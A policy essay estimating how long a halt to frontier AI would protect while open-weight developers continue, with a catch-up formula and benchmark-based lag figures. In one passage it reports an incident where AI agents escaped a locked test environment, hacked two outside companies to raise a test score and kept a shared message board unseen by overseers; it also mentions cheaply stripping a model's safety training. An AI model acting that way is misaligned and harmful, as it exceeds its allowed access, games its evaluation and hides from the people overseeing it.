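# How long a halt to frontier AI would protect if open-weight developers carry on

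## Frontier models, open-weight models and what a halt would stop

A halt to frontier AI would stop the development of AI models more capable than today's best. People who favour a halt, or want the option of one, hope to gain time to learn how to control such systems and to prepare for their misuse. A common objection is that some developers would carry on. Several companies, most of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download, and the best of these trail the best American models by only a few months, according to the research group Epoch AI's topic page *Open-weight models*. If those companies kept working, the halt would protect the world only until they caught up. How long that would take depends first on what exactly the halt would stop, and then on chips, researchers and politics.

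### Closed and open weights

A large language model is a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that uses them. The numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and each one sets how strongly one part of the network influences another. At the start of training they are random. A computer then works through an enormous quantity of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. In later stages the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that runs, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Finding good weights takes months on thousands of expensive chips, but copying them takes no longer than copying any other file of the same size.

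The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send in text and get text back, without access to the weights. The company can therefore log requests, refuse some of them, tighten its safeguards overnight or switch the model off. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to them (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The models stayed off the market for twenty days, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026).

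An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, usually on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models for download. Anyone can copy the model, run it on their own or rented machines, and train it further, including to remove its refusals. Open-weight models are not necessarily open-source, because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the training code.

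Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The developer can delete the download page or change the licence, and a court can order it to do both, but copies on other people's machines will keep working because they need no connection to the developer. This matters more as the models improve. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The owner of a closed model with that ability could start blocking such requests the same day, but no one can do that for GLM-5.3, or withdraw the abilities of its successors once their weights are released.

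### Who is at the frontier

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached. In late 2026, the three companies at the frontier are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All are American, and all keep their strongest models closed.

Frontier developers don't release all their models, so the public frontier, which counts only released models, is behind the true one. In April Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Within a week it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

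The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies: Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, Z.ai, DeepSeek, and Alibaba, which publishes many of its Qwen models but keeps others closed. Some American companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, also publish weights, though OpenAI's open models are much weaker than the ones it sells. Developers behind the frontier are followers, and those that publish their weights matter most to the argument about a halt.

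One shortcut for followers is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to a great many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only the answers, so keeping the stronger model's weights secret does not by itself prevent distillation.

### Four measures that go by the name of a pause

People who call for a "pause" may have any of four measures in mind, and the four stop different things.

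The most direct kind of halt is to stop training stronger models. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Such a rule would need more careful wording now. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond argued in the summer of 2026 that the newest capabilities come mostly from "post-training", the further training of an existing model, on long tasks and in older data centres. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the argument at length in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. If Hammond is right, a ban on large new training runs would miss much of what now produces new capabilities.

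A government could instead cap the computing power that companies spend on research. Much of a company's computing goes into experiments, and with less of it, researchers would find better methods more slowly. But a company could still reach any given level of capability, only later. If a government stopped large training runs but not research, researchers could test improvements on small models and save them to use when the halt ended.

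A company can also withhold a new model, training it but not releasing it. Anthropic did this with Mythos in the spring, and thezvi recounts that OpenAI did it briefly in August, when it locked down Astra after invoking the "critical" threshold in its safety policy. Withholding keeps a dangerous ability from criminals and the model's outputs from anyone who would distil them. It does not stop the frontier from advancing inside the company, which can use the withheld model to help build the next one. Axios reported that by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Withholding therefore helps a good deal against misuse by outsiders but very little against a loss of control inside the laboratory.

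The last of the four is withdrawal, the removal of models that people already use, as in June. It works only on closed models. It lowers the public frontier for a while but does not affect development, except where developers relied on the withdrawn model in their own work.

"Halt" here means the first measure, a stop to developing models more capable than today's best by any kind of training, including post-training. It does not withdraw existing models, so customers could keep using them and followers could keep querying them. Research on small models could continue unless a cap were added.

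Pacing means deliberately developing AI below maximum speed, without stopping. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it more broadly as delaying when AIs above a set capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, which would make a halt one form of pacing. Most of the people who took up the word in 2026 meant something much milder. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the slowdown that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind was temporary and would leave progress "still much faster than even today's rate". When pacing keeps the frontier moving, followers may never catch up, but during a halt every month of their progress closes part of the gap.

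### The calls to slow down in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the demand for a slowdown came mainly from academics, campaigners and sceptics of the industry. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. According to Axios, it was the first leading developer to do so explicitly. Anthropic said it was worried that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, which the field calls recursive self-improvement.

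On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a locked test environment and reached the open internet. There they hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on the cybersecurity test they were taking. Arguably worse, the investigation found that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months of training, and nobody had noticed until the break-in.

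OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Axios later described the pause more narrowly, as covering parts of frontier-model development. It is the closest that any leading developer is known to have come to a halt in 2026, but it was partial, temporary and confined to one company. GPT-6 Astra came out about six weeks after the disclosure.

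A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi reprinted it in full the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, when it had 1,224 signatures. About 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. The share was much larger among senior people, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

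The signers wanted the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI does much of the work of developing AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their request was more modest than some headlines implied. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use "if it ever becomes necessary". The signers' reason for going to the government was that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.

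Earlier in July, another open letter defended open weights as part of the tradition of open-source software. Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position instead, in which Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

A few people did call for an immediate halt. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted their companies' past promises to stop if risks outran safeguards, and told them to keep those promises. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further than most of the field and rejected the premise that no company can reasonably stop alone. Irving thought the danger had grown so great that continuing was irrational for each laboratory individually, and that the first to stop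 would make it easier for the others to follow. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took a position closer to the middle. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's hope, expressed in early September, for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

### What Amodei's September essay proposes

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the fullest proposal so far from the head of a leading company. It gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which did little harm. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of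 hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

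According to Parekh's summary, Amodei prefers to base the second step on checkpoints tied to what a model can do. For example, a model that can break out of common test environments would need certified evidence of its alignment before release. Amodei thinks limits on training compute, or on the use of AI inside AI companies, would be easier to game. The options for the third step range from a ban on AI for bioweapons, which Amodei thinks is feasible, to a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely any time soon. Between these are shared testing before release and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

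Amodei does not propose a halt, writing that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. Even the milder plan depends on outside evaluators being able to tell whether a company is keeping its commitments, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they could. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because the law puts them there. Karpf expects evaluators who work at a company's invitation, for a fraction of its salaries, to end up applying for jobs at the company. A halt would also be hard to verify, since training happens inside private data centres. Neither government adopted the plan as written. Beijing denounced it, and Washington settled in late September for a voluntary accord with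 six companies, reported by Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Amodei thinks the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. But in Parekh's paraphrase of the essay, democracies can slow down only as far as US companies' lead over authoritarian countries allows. Amodei therefore wants that lead to be as large as possible, and asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open weights, so the lead over China is largely the same as the lead over open-weight models. Current estimates put that lead at months,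 well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

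## The argument and the assumptions it needs

If the best open-weight models are only months behind, a halt to frontier AI would seem to give only months of protection. That conclusion depends on the size of the lag, but also on who stops, whether everyone else keeps going, and how fast they would go with nobody ahead of them.

### Five premises

In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a February post on the forum LessWrong, Knaan Harpaz (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models at anywhere from a few months to a year and a half, depending on how it is measured. Harpaz treats the exact figure as almost irrelevant, writing that "once a frontier model achieves genuinely dangerous capabilities, the clock starts". On this view, even if the leading companies solved alignment, vetted every customer and stopped all misuse of their own models, none of it would matter once an open-weight model had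 the same capabilities, because removing a downloaded model's safety training costs next to nothing. Researchers did it to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in under an hour on a single chip, for less than $2.50.

Knaan Harpaz was attacking the idea that safety work at the leading companies is enough, so the clock in the post starts when one of them builds something dangerous. In the argument about a halt it starts earlier, on the day the leaders stop. That argument has five premises:

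1. The halt stops only the frontier developers.
2. The followers carry on.
3. They carry on at the same speed as before.
4. They publish the weights of what they build.
5. Nobody can take the weights back.

Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. The last is close to certain, and Knaan Harpaz points out that it holds for leaked weights as well as published ones. Publishing is a business decision that a company or its government can change, and Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed. Whether the followers would carry on depends mostly on politics. Amodei assumes they would, and rejects a halt in the November essay partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The AI Futures Project thinks China might voluntarily follow an American slowdown, because it also wants AI development to go safely.

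The lag describes past progress, so using it as a forecast requires the premise about speed, which people seldom state. If a follower is now where the leader was four months ago, we can conclude that it will need four months to reach the leader's present position only by assuming that the leader's stopping changes nothing about how the follower works.

Whether a follower releases its model's weights doesn't affect the calculation of how long a halt would protect. A dangerous model would exist on the same date either way. But if the model stayed on the follower's own servers, the follower or its government could still switch it off.

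### The older idea of spending a lead

The idea that a developer can use its lead to work on safety was already familiar in 2023. That year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought the technology dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, a summary published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organisers could find nobody to argue for the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter, though many participants had signed the letter.

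The proposal closest to the present argument was the "surgical pause". The leading laboratory would carry on as usual until just before dangerous AI, so that alignment researchers had the most advanced models to experiment on. It would then stop and use its whole lead for safety work. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years away, the right length of pause would be just under two years. In theory, a single leading company could do this without a treaty, a law or the consent of its rivals, and OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something similar. Astral Codex Ten noted the obvious problem that nobody might know how close dangerous AI was or how large the lead was.

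Nora Belrose used the same limit to argue against pausing. She argued that progress in countries that did not pause would set "a deadline after which the pause must end". As the deadline approached, political pressure to lift the pause would grow, and a gradual restart would become harder. Her objection is stronger now, because if the lead is four months rather than two years, the surgical rule allows a pause of just under four months.

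The current form of the idea tries to change what the followers do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one frontier company stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and start training again if the others do not stop too. The company loses part of its lead if followers and rivals carry on, but if they stop, the second premise is false and the lag no longer limits how long the halt protects. Responding to a post by Alexander against unilateral pauses, Irving argues that a promise to pause only if rivals do is not necessarily easier to get from a company, because keeping it means acting on ambiguous evidence about the rivals, which companies tend not to do.

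### From the lag to the protection

How much time a halt buys can be worked out from four quantities. Call the capability whose arrival the halt should delay the danger level, and the capability at which the halt leaves the frontier the frozen level. Then:

- *L* is the lag, in months: how long ago the frontier stood where the best open-weight model stands now.
- *m* is how many months short of the danger level the frontier is when it halts.
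- *s*₁ is the followers' speed factor in the catch-up phase, while they are still climbing to the frozen level. A speed factor is their speed after the halt divided by their speed before it, so 1 means no change and 0.5 means half as fast.
- *s*₂ is their speed factor in the lead phase, once they have passed the frozen level and have nobody in front of them.

Count the months from the day of the halt. Without a halt, the frontier reaches the danger level in month *m*. With one, the first system at that level has to come from a follower, which must cover two stretches. The frontier took *L* months over the first, from the follower's present position up to the frozen level, so the follower needs *L*/*s*₁. The second runs from the frozen level to the danger level. The frontier would have taken *m* months over it, and the follower takes *m*/*s*₂. The protection is the follower's arrival date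 minus the date on which the frontier would have arrived:

**protection = *L*/*s*₁ + *m*/*s*₂ − *m* = *L*/*s*₁ + *m*(1/*s*₂ − 1)**

If both speed factors are 1, the second term disappears and the protection equals the lag, *L*. It no longer depends on the time remaining to the danger level, so halting two years before that level is reached gives the same protection as halting a week before.

For example, take *L* = 4, the average lag Epoch AI has measured since January 2026, and an illustrative *m* of six months.

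| Speed in catch-up phase (*s*₁) | Speed in lead phase (*s*₂) | Followers reach frozen level | Followers reach danger level | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | month 4 | month 10 | 4 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | month 4 | month 16 | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | month 8 | month 20 | 14 months |
| 1 | 2 | month 4 | month 7 | 1 month |
| 1 | 3 | month 4 | month 6 | none |
| 2 | 2 | month 2 | month 5 | −1 month |

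Halving the followers' speed only in the lead phase raises the protection from 4 months to 10. An error of a month or two in the measured lag has a much smaller effect.

At unchanged speed, the followers reach the danger level in month 10 with or without the halt. Without it, they would be four months behind the frontier companies. The halt therefore doesn't delay the dangerous open-weight model, but it removes the four months in which only the frontier companies would have had such a system. That is a four-month gain for someone who fears that one of those companies will lose control of the first dangerous system. Someone who fears what criminals will do with a downloaded model gains nothing, and may lose, since the frontier companies could have used the stronger model during those months to find and fix weaknesses. In general, the protection equals the lag plus however long the halt delays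 the open-weight model, and there is a delay only if the followers slow down.

In a surgical pause, the frontier companies would restart just as the followers caught up. They would reach the danger level *m* months later, and the protection would be *L*/*s*₁, however fast the followers would have moved in the lead phase. The AI Futures Project seems to reason this way about China. It puts the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, which implies a catch-up speed between a third and two thirds of the present one. It concludes that slowing down at home could buy "at most a year or so", and expects the US to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

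Whether to resume at that point depends on how fast the followers would advance in the lead phase. If they would go on at their old speed, a longer halt gains no further time and gives them the lead. If they would go on at half speed, resuming in the example gives up six months of protection. Progress could also jump at the restart, because chips and methods keep improving during a pause and companies then use the accumulated improvements all at once. Participants in the 2023 debate called this compute overhang. If the restarted companies made their last six months of progress in four months, the pause would gain two months instead of four.

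### What the formula simplifies

The formula assumes that capability can be measured on a single scale, that everyone advances along it at a steady pace, and that followers stay a constant distance behind. Real progress is less regular. If AI progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei says, the frontier advanced further in the last four months than in the four before, and a follower continuing at its own recent pace would need more than four months to catch up. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on its capabilities index. A follower gaining two points a month would close that gap in four months, but at one point a month it would need eight. If the lag had been shrinking, that would suggest a catch-up time shorter than the lag.

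Acceleration complicates the lead phase further. Frontier developers would have covered the last stretch with their own steadily improving models helping to write the code and run the experiments. "Unchanged speed" therefore has to mean the speed the followers would have had if the frontier had kept moving, including any acceleration. That is a lot to assume of developers with weaker models and fewer chips, especially if the halt comes early.

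There may also be no single danger level. A model could become dangerous in cyberattacks well before it could help anyone make a pathogen or could escape its developer's control, and followers may be closer behind in some of these skills than in others. Each danger would then have its own *m* and probably its own *L*.

Finally, the formula assumes that nobody steals the frozen models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China or another state can steal the weights or the methods behind them. Theft of the weights would end the catch-up phase immediately, reducing the formula's first term to zero. If the thieves then progressed at the usual speed, the halt would provide no protection.

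### Halting too late, and halting when others speed up

Once the frontier has passed the danger level, a halt cannot delay the first dangerous system, because it already exists. A halt can still delay the first dangerous open-weight system, but only if it slows open-weight developers. Suppose the frontier passed the danger level a month ago and open-weight models are four months behind. If open-weight developers keep their current pace, they will reach that level in three months, whether or not the frontier companies halt. If the halt reduces their pace by half, they will need six months, a delay of three. The frontier may already have passed the danger level for finding and exploiting software flaws, given what Claude Mythos could do in April.

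The followers might also speed up. Belrose predicted in 2023 that a pause would drive the least safety-conscious researchers to laboratories in countries that had not paused, and that governments there would invest heavily to get ahead while they could. In the example with six months to go, the followers would have to triple their speed in the lead phase, or go about 1.7 times as fast throughout, to cancel the protection. A few departing researchers seem unlikely to produce a speed-up that large. But with two years to go, a speed-up of only 20% in the lead phase cancels the protection, and anything beyond that makes the danger level arrive earlier than it would have without the halt.

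A change of speed lengthens or shortens the protection from an early halt more than that from a late one, because it has longer to act. A halt with two years to go protects for 28 months if followers move at half speed in the lead phase. Timing makes no difference in the simple argument, but it matters once either speed changes. Somebody who expects followers to slow down therefore has a reason to halt early that the advocates of a surgical pause did not consider.

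Knaan Harpaz proposes to slow the followers by stopping the production and sale of new AI chips for training, because developers of open models depend on buying chips in quantity, while the leading companies already own large clusters. In the formula, this is meant to lower both speed factors. Harpaz notes that the proposal could fail if existing stockpiles are enough for dangerous training runs, if better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, or if models go on improving by "thinking longer" on ordinary hardware.

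### The opposing thesis: followers are downstream of the frontier

A chip ban might not be necessary if followers advance mainly because the frontier does. *America First*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, describes a tension between two claims by American AI leaders: that China could overtake the US if American companies slow down, and that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to copying American models. If the second claim is right, the essay argues, a company racing to keep up may not be able to take the lead when the leader slows, and limiting the pace of American models alone might slow the whole world without a treaty.

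The essay offers this as speculation, and its evidence is thin. Most of it comes from posts on X, including a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of what went into Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had just released. The essay also acknowledges that Chinese teams are very talented and invented several techniques now central to American models. It proposes a new statistic, the proportion of each non-American release that is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models". The word "public" matters because part of the essay's case concerns withholding models rather than halting development. It argues that American companies could slow their releases while continuing to advance internally, which would preserve the American lead by depriving followers of models to copy.

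Other sources support this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China plans to "fast follow": it expects to need ten years to match American chip production, and hopes that smuggled chips and stolen advances will meanwhile keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic claims the US would gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in chip exports and cracking down on distillation. Anthropic sells the models that distillers copy, so it has an obvious reason to stress how much this copying matters.

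These figures describe how far followers would fall behind a frontier that kept moving, not how fast they would advance behind one that stopped, but the two are related. If losing American help widened the lag from 4 months to 16 over two years, the followers would have made 12 months of progress in 24 months, a speed factor of 0.5.

The statistic that *America First* asks for would translate into the formula in a similar way. Suppose half of the followers' progress comes from the frontier, and this half disappears once they pass the frozen level, with nothing to replace it. Then *s*₂ is 0.5, and the protection in the example is 10 months. It rises to 22 months if the share is three quarters, and to 58 months if it is nine tenths. If the share is only a fifth, the protection is five and a half months, hardly more than the lag. When the share is high, the result is so sensitive to it that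 even a good estimate would leave a wide range.

The share of past progress that came from copying is also an uncertain guide to how fast followers would progress alone. Followers copy because it takes fewer resources than discovery. A company that can no longer copy will put its people and chips to work on discovery and may recover some of the lost speed, so the makers of a model that owes half its abilities to American ones would not necessarily work half as fast alone. But they may slow by more than half if their own research mostly adapts ideas that the leaders have already shown to work, because those ideas would stop coming.

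The downstream thesis is more convincing for the lead phase than for the catch-up phase. In its July position on open weights, Anthropic wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot help them catch up with it or pass it. While the frontier is moving, that keeps them permanently behind. If it stopped, they could continue to learn from the frozen models until they had nearly caught up, and only then would they have to make progress on their own. A follower might therefore reach the frozen level at close to its old speed and then slow sharply.

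This also removes most of the tension that *America First* found. Chinese companies can depend heavily on American models and still build something dangerous first if the halt lasts long enough. They would reach the danger level in month 28 of the example if they moved at a quarter of their old speed in the lead phase. A halt that gained 22 months should look fairly attractive to Amodei, who wants a year or two for alignment work, unless nobody could be sure of ending it in time.

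tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask instead what the gap would look like if the US slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the US. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers returning from abroad, and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models in their own work. They single out distillation, because it plausibly contributes a lot and governments and companies could do something about it. A halt on its own would not cut off most of these sources. The smuggled chips would keep running and the frozen models would keep answering questions, while spies and returning researchers would have fewer new discoveries to bring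 home.

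## How far open-weight models are behind

Estimates of *L* for 2026 range from two to ten months, even though it looks like the easiest quantity in the formula to find, since anyone can test an open-weight model and compare it with closed ones. The estimates differ partly because open-weight models are closer behind in some skills than in others. Much of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about what counts as catching up.

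### Lag and catch-up time

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, and it scored about the same on several benchmarks as OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out on 12 September 2024. R1 was therefore 130 days behind, or a little over four months.

Those 130 days were also the catch-up time, meaning how long OpenAI's lead of September 2024 lasted, but nobody could know that until R1 was released. The catch-up time for the present frontier can only be forecast, because no follower has reached it yet. How long a halt protects depends on the catch-up time, and the lag is only a measurable stand-in for it.

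### Estimates of general capability

Different models take different tests, and 60% on one test may be harder to get than 90% on another. Epoch AI therefore combines the results in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a statistical model to give each test a difficulty and each AI model a single capability score, choosing the values that together best predict all the results. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162.

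In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and the lag was briefly zero.

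The four-month figure comes from May 2026. For each day since 1 January, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It then averaged the lags. The average gap in score is 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) used another scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The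 best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, at the level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June.

The lag is therefore shortest on release day. A developer that released a model every three months, each two months behind on release day, would be three and a half months behind on average. This probably explains part of the difference between Raschka's 64 days and Epoch AI's four months.

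An open-weight model's release date is ambiguous because developers may announce a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights only at the end of the month, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Someone worried about what criminals will do with a downloaded model should measure the lag to the day the weights come out, while someone worried that a developer will lose control of its own model should measure it to the earlier day when the developer first has the model.

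Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range from four to 14. That is twice its estimate for open-weight models over almost the same period. One reason is that American open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 were well ahead of Chinese ones in 2024. The other is that Epoch AI used a stricter rule for the Chinese estimate, treating a Chinese and an American model as equal only if their scores were within one point of each other. American open-weight models have since fallen behind, so the estimated lag now depends more on which rule is used than on whether Chinese or open-weight models are measured.

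The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, also estimates longer lags than Epoch AI's four months. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

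### Why 8 points is nearer seven months than four

On a graph of scores against dates, with one line for the best closed model and another for the best open-weight model, the lag in months is the horizontal distance between the lines and the gap in points is the vertical distance. The two can change independently. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.0, a level that closed models had first passed five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro. The best closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 7.6 points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 10.7 points, while the lag grew by three days.

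According to Epoch AI, the closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it takes 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months to rise by 8 points, the average gap between closed and open-weight models. This seems inconsistent with the average lag of four months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI defines "not significantly better". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in as few as 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month is unsurprising because a straight trend line only approximates uneven jumps.

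The lenient rule is sensible for judging whether an open-weight model might already have caught up, but planning a halt requires a best guess, and the strict rule is better for that.

Epoch AI's published scores also show how long past leads lasted. Between September 2024 and February 2026, closed models set ten records on the index that an open-weight model had beaten by July 2026. The months below run from the closed model's release to the release or announcement of the first open-weight model with a higher score.

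| Closed record-holder | Released | First open-weight model above it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
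| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

Open-weight models that caught up with a frontier record took an average of 6.7 months to do so. This is the closest historical equivalent to what would follow a halt, when open-weight models would be catching up with the last record set before it. If anything, the average is a little low, because it leaves out records that open-weight models had not yet caught up with. For example, no open-weight model had beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, by mid-August.

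A third calculation uses the followers' own rate of improvement. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to each developer's ECI scores and found that Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2. At those rates, Moonshot would close an 8-point gap in seven months and Z.ai in six.

So for general capability on the ECI, six or seven months is a better value of *L* than four. With both speed factors at 1, the halt in the earlier example would protect for that long. That is still too short for anyone who needs years, but it adds more than half to the usual figure without assuming that followers slow down.

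Models come out at intervals, so even a single model's lag is a range. Kimi K3 scored above GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. When Moonshot announced K3, it was 5.3 months behind the first and 4.4 months behind the second. For DeepSeek-R1 on the same index, the range is 34 to 130 days. Raschka's rule is to count from the first closed model that scored at least as high, which always gives the shorter lag. Fitting a trend line avoids choosing between the two, but it would smooth out a real change of pace.

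### Tuning to public benchmarks

All these figures depend on a benchmark score meaning the same for an open-weight model as for a closed one, which it may not. When a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can train on very similar tasks, or fail to filter the questions themselves out of its training data. The model's score then rises faster than its ability to do other work. Closed developers do this too, but there are signs that open-weight developers do it more.

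In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were further behind closed models on private tests than on public ones. They were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions are not openly available. The comparison divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model crossed each step.

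Part of that difference could be an artefact of the testing. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often avoid Chinese developers' own servers and use a copy of the open-weight model hosted by another company. If that company has set it up badly, the model will score lower than it should. Some of the private tests are also only partly private. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, which could have made closed models look better than they are.

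CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 avoid the hosting problem because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which a model repairs faults in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified are crowded near the top, which narrows the differences between models, but I doubt that alone explains why the gap is six points there and 36 on PortBench.

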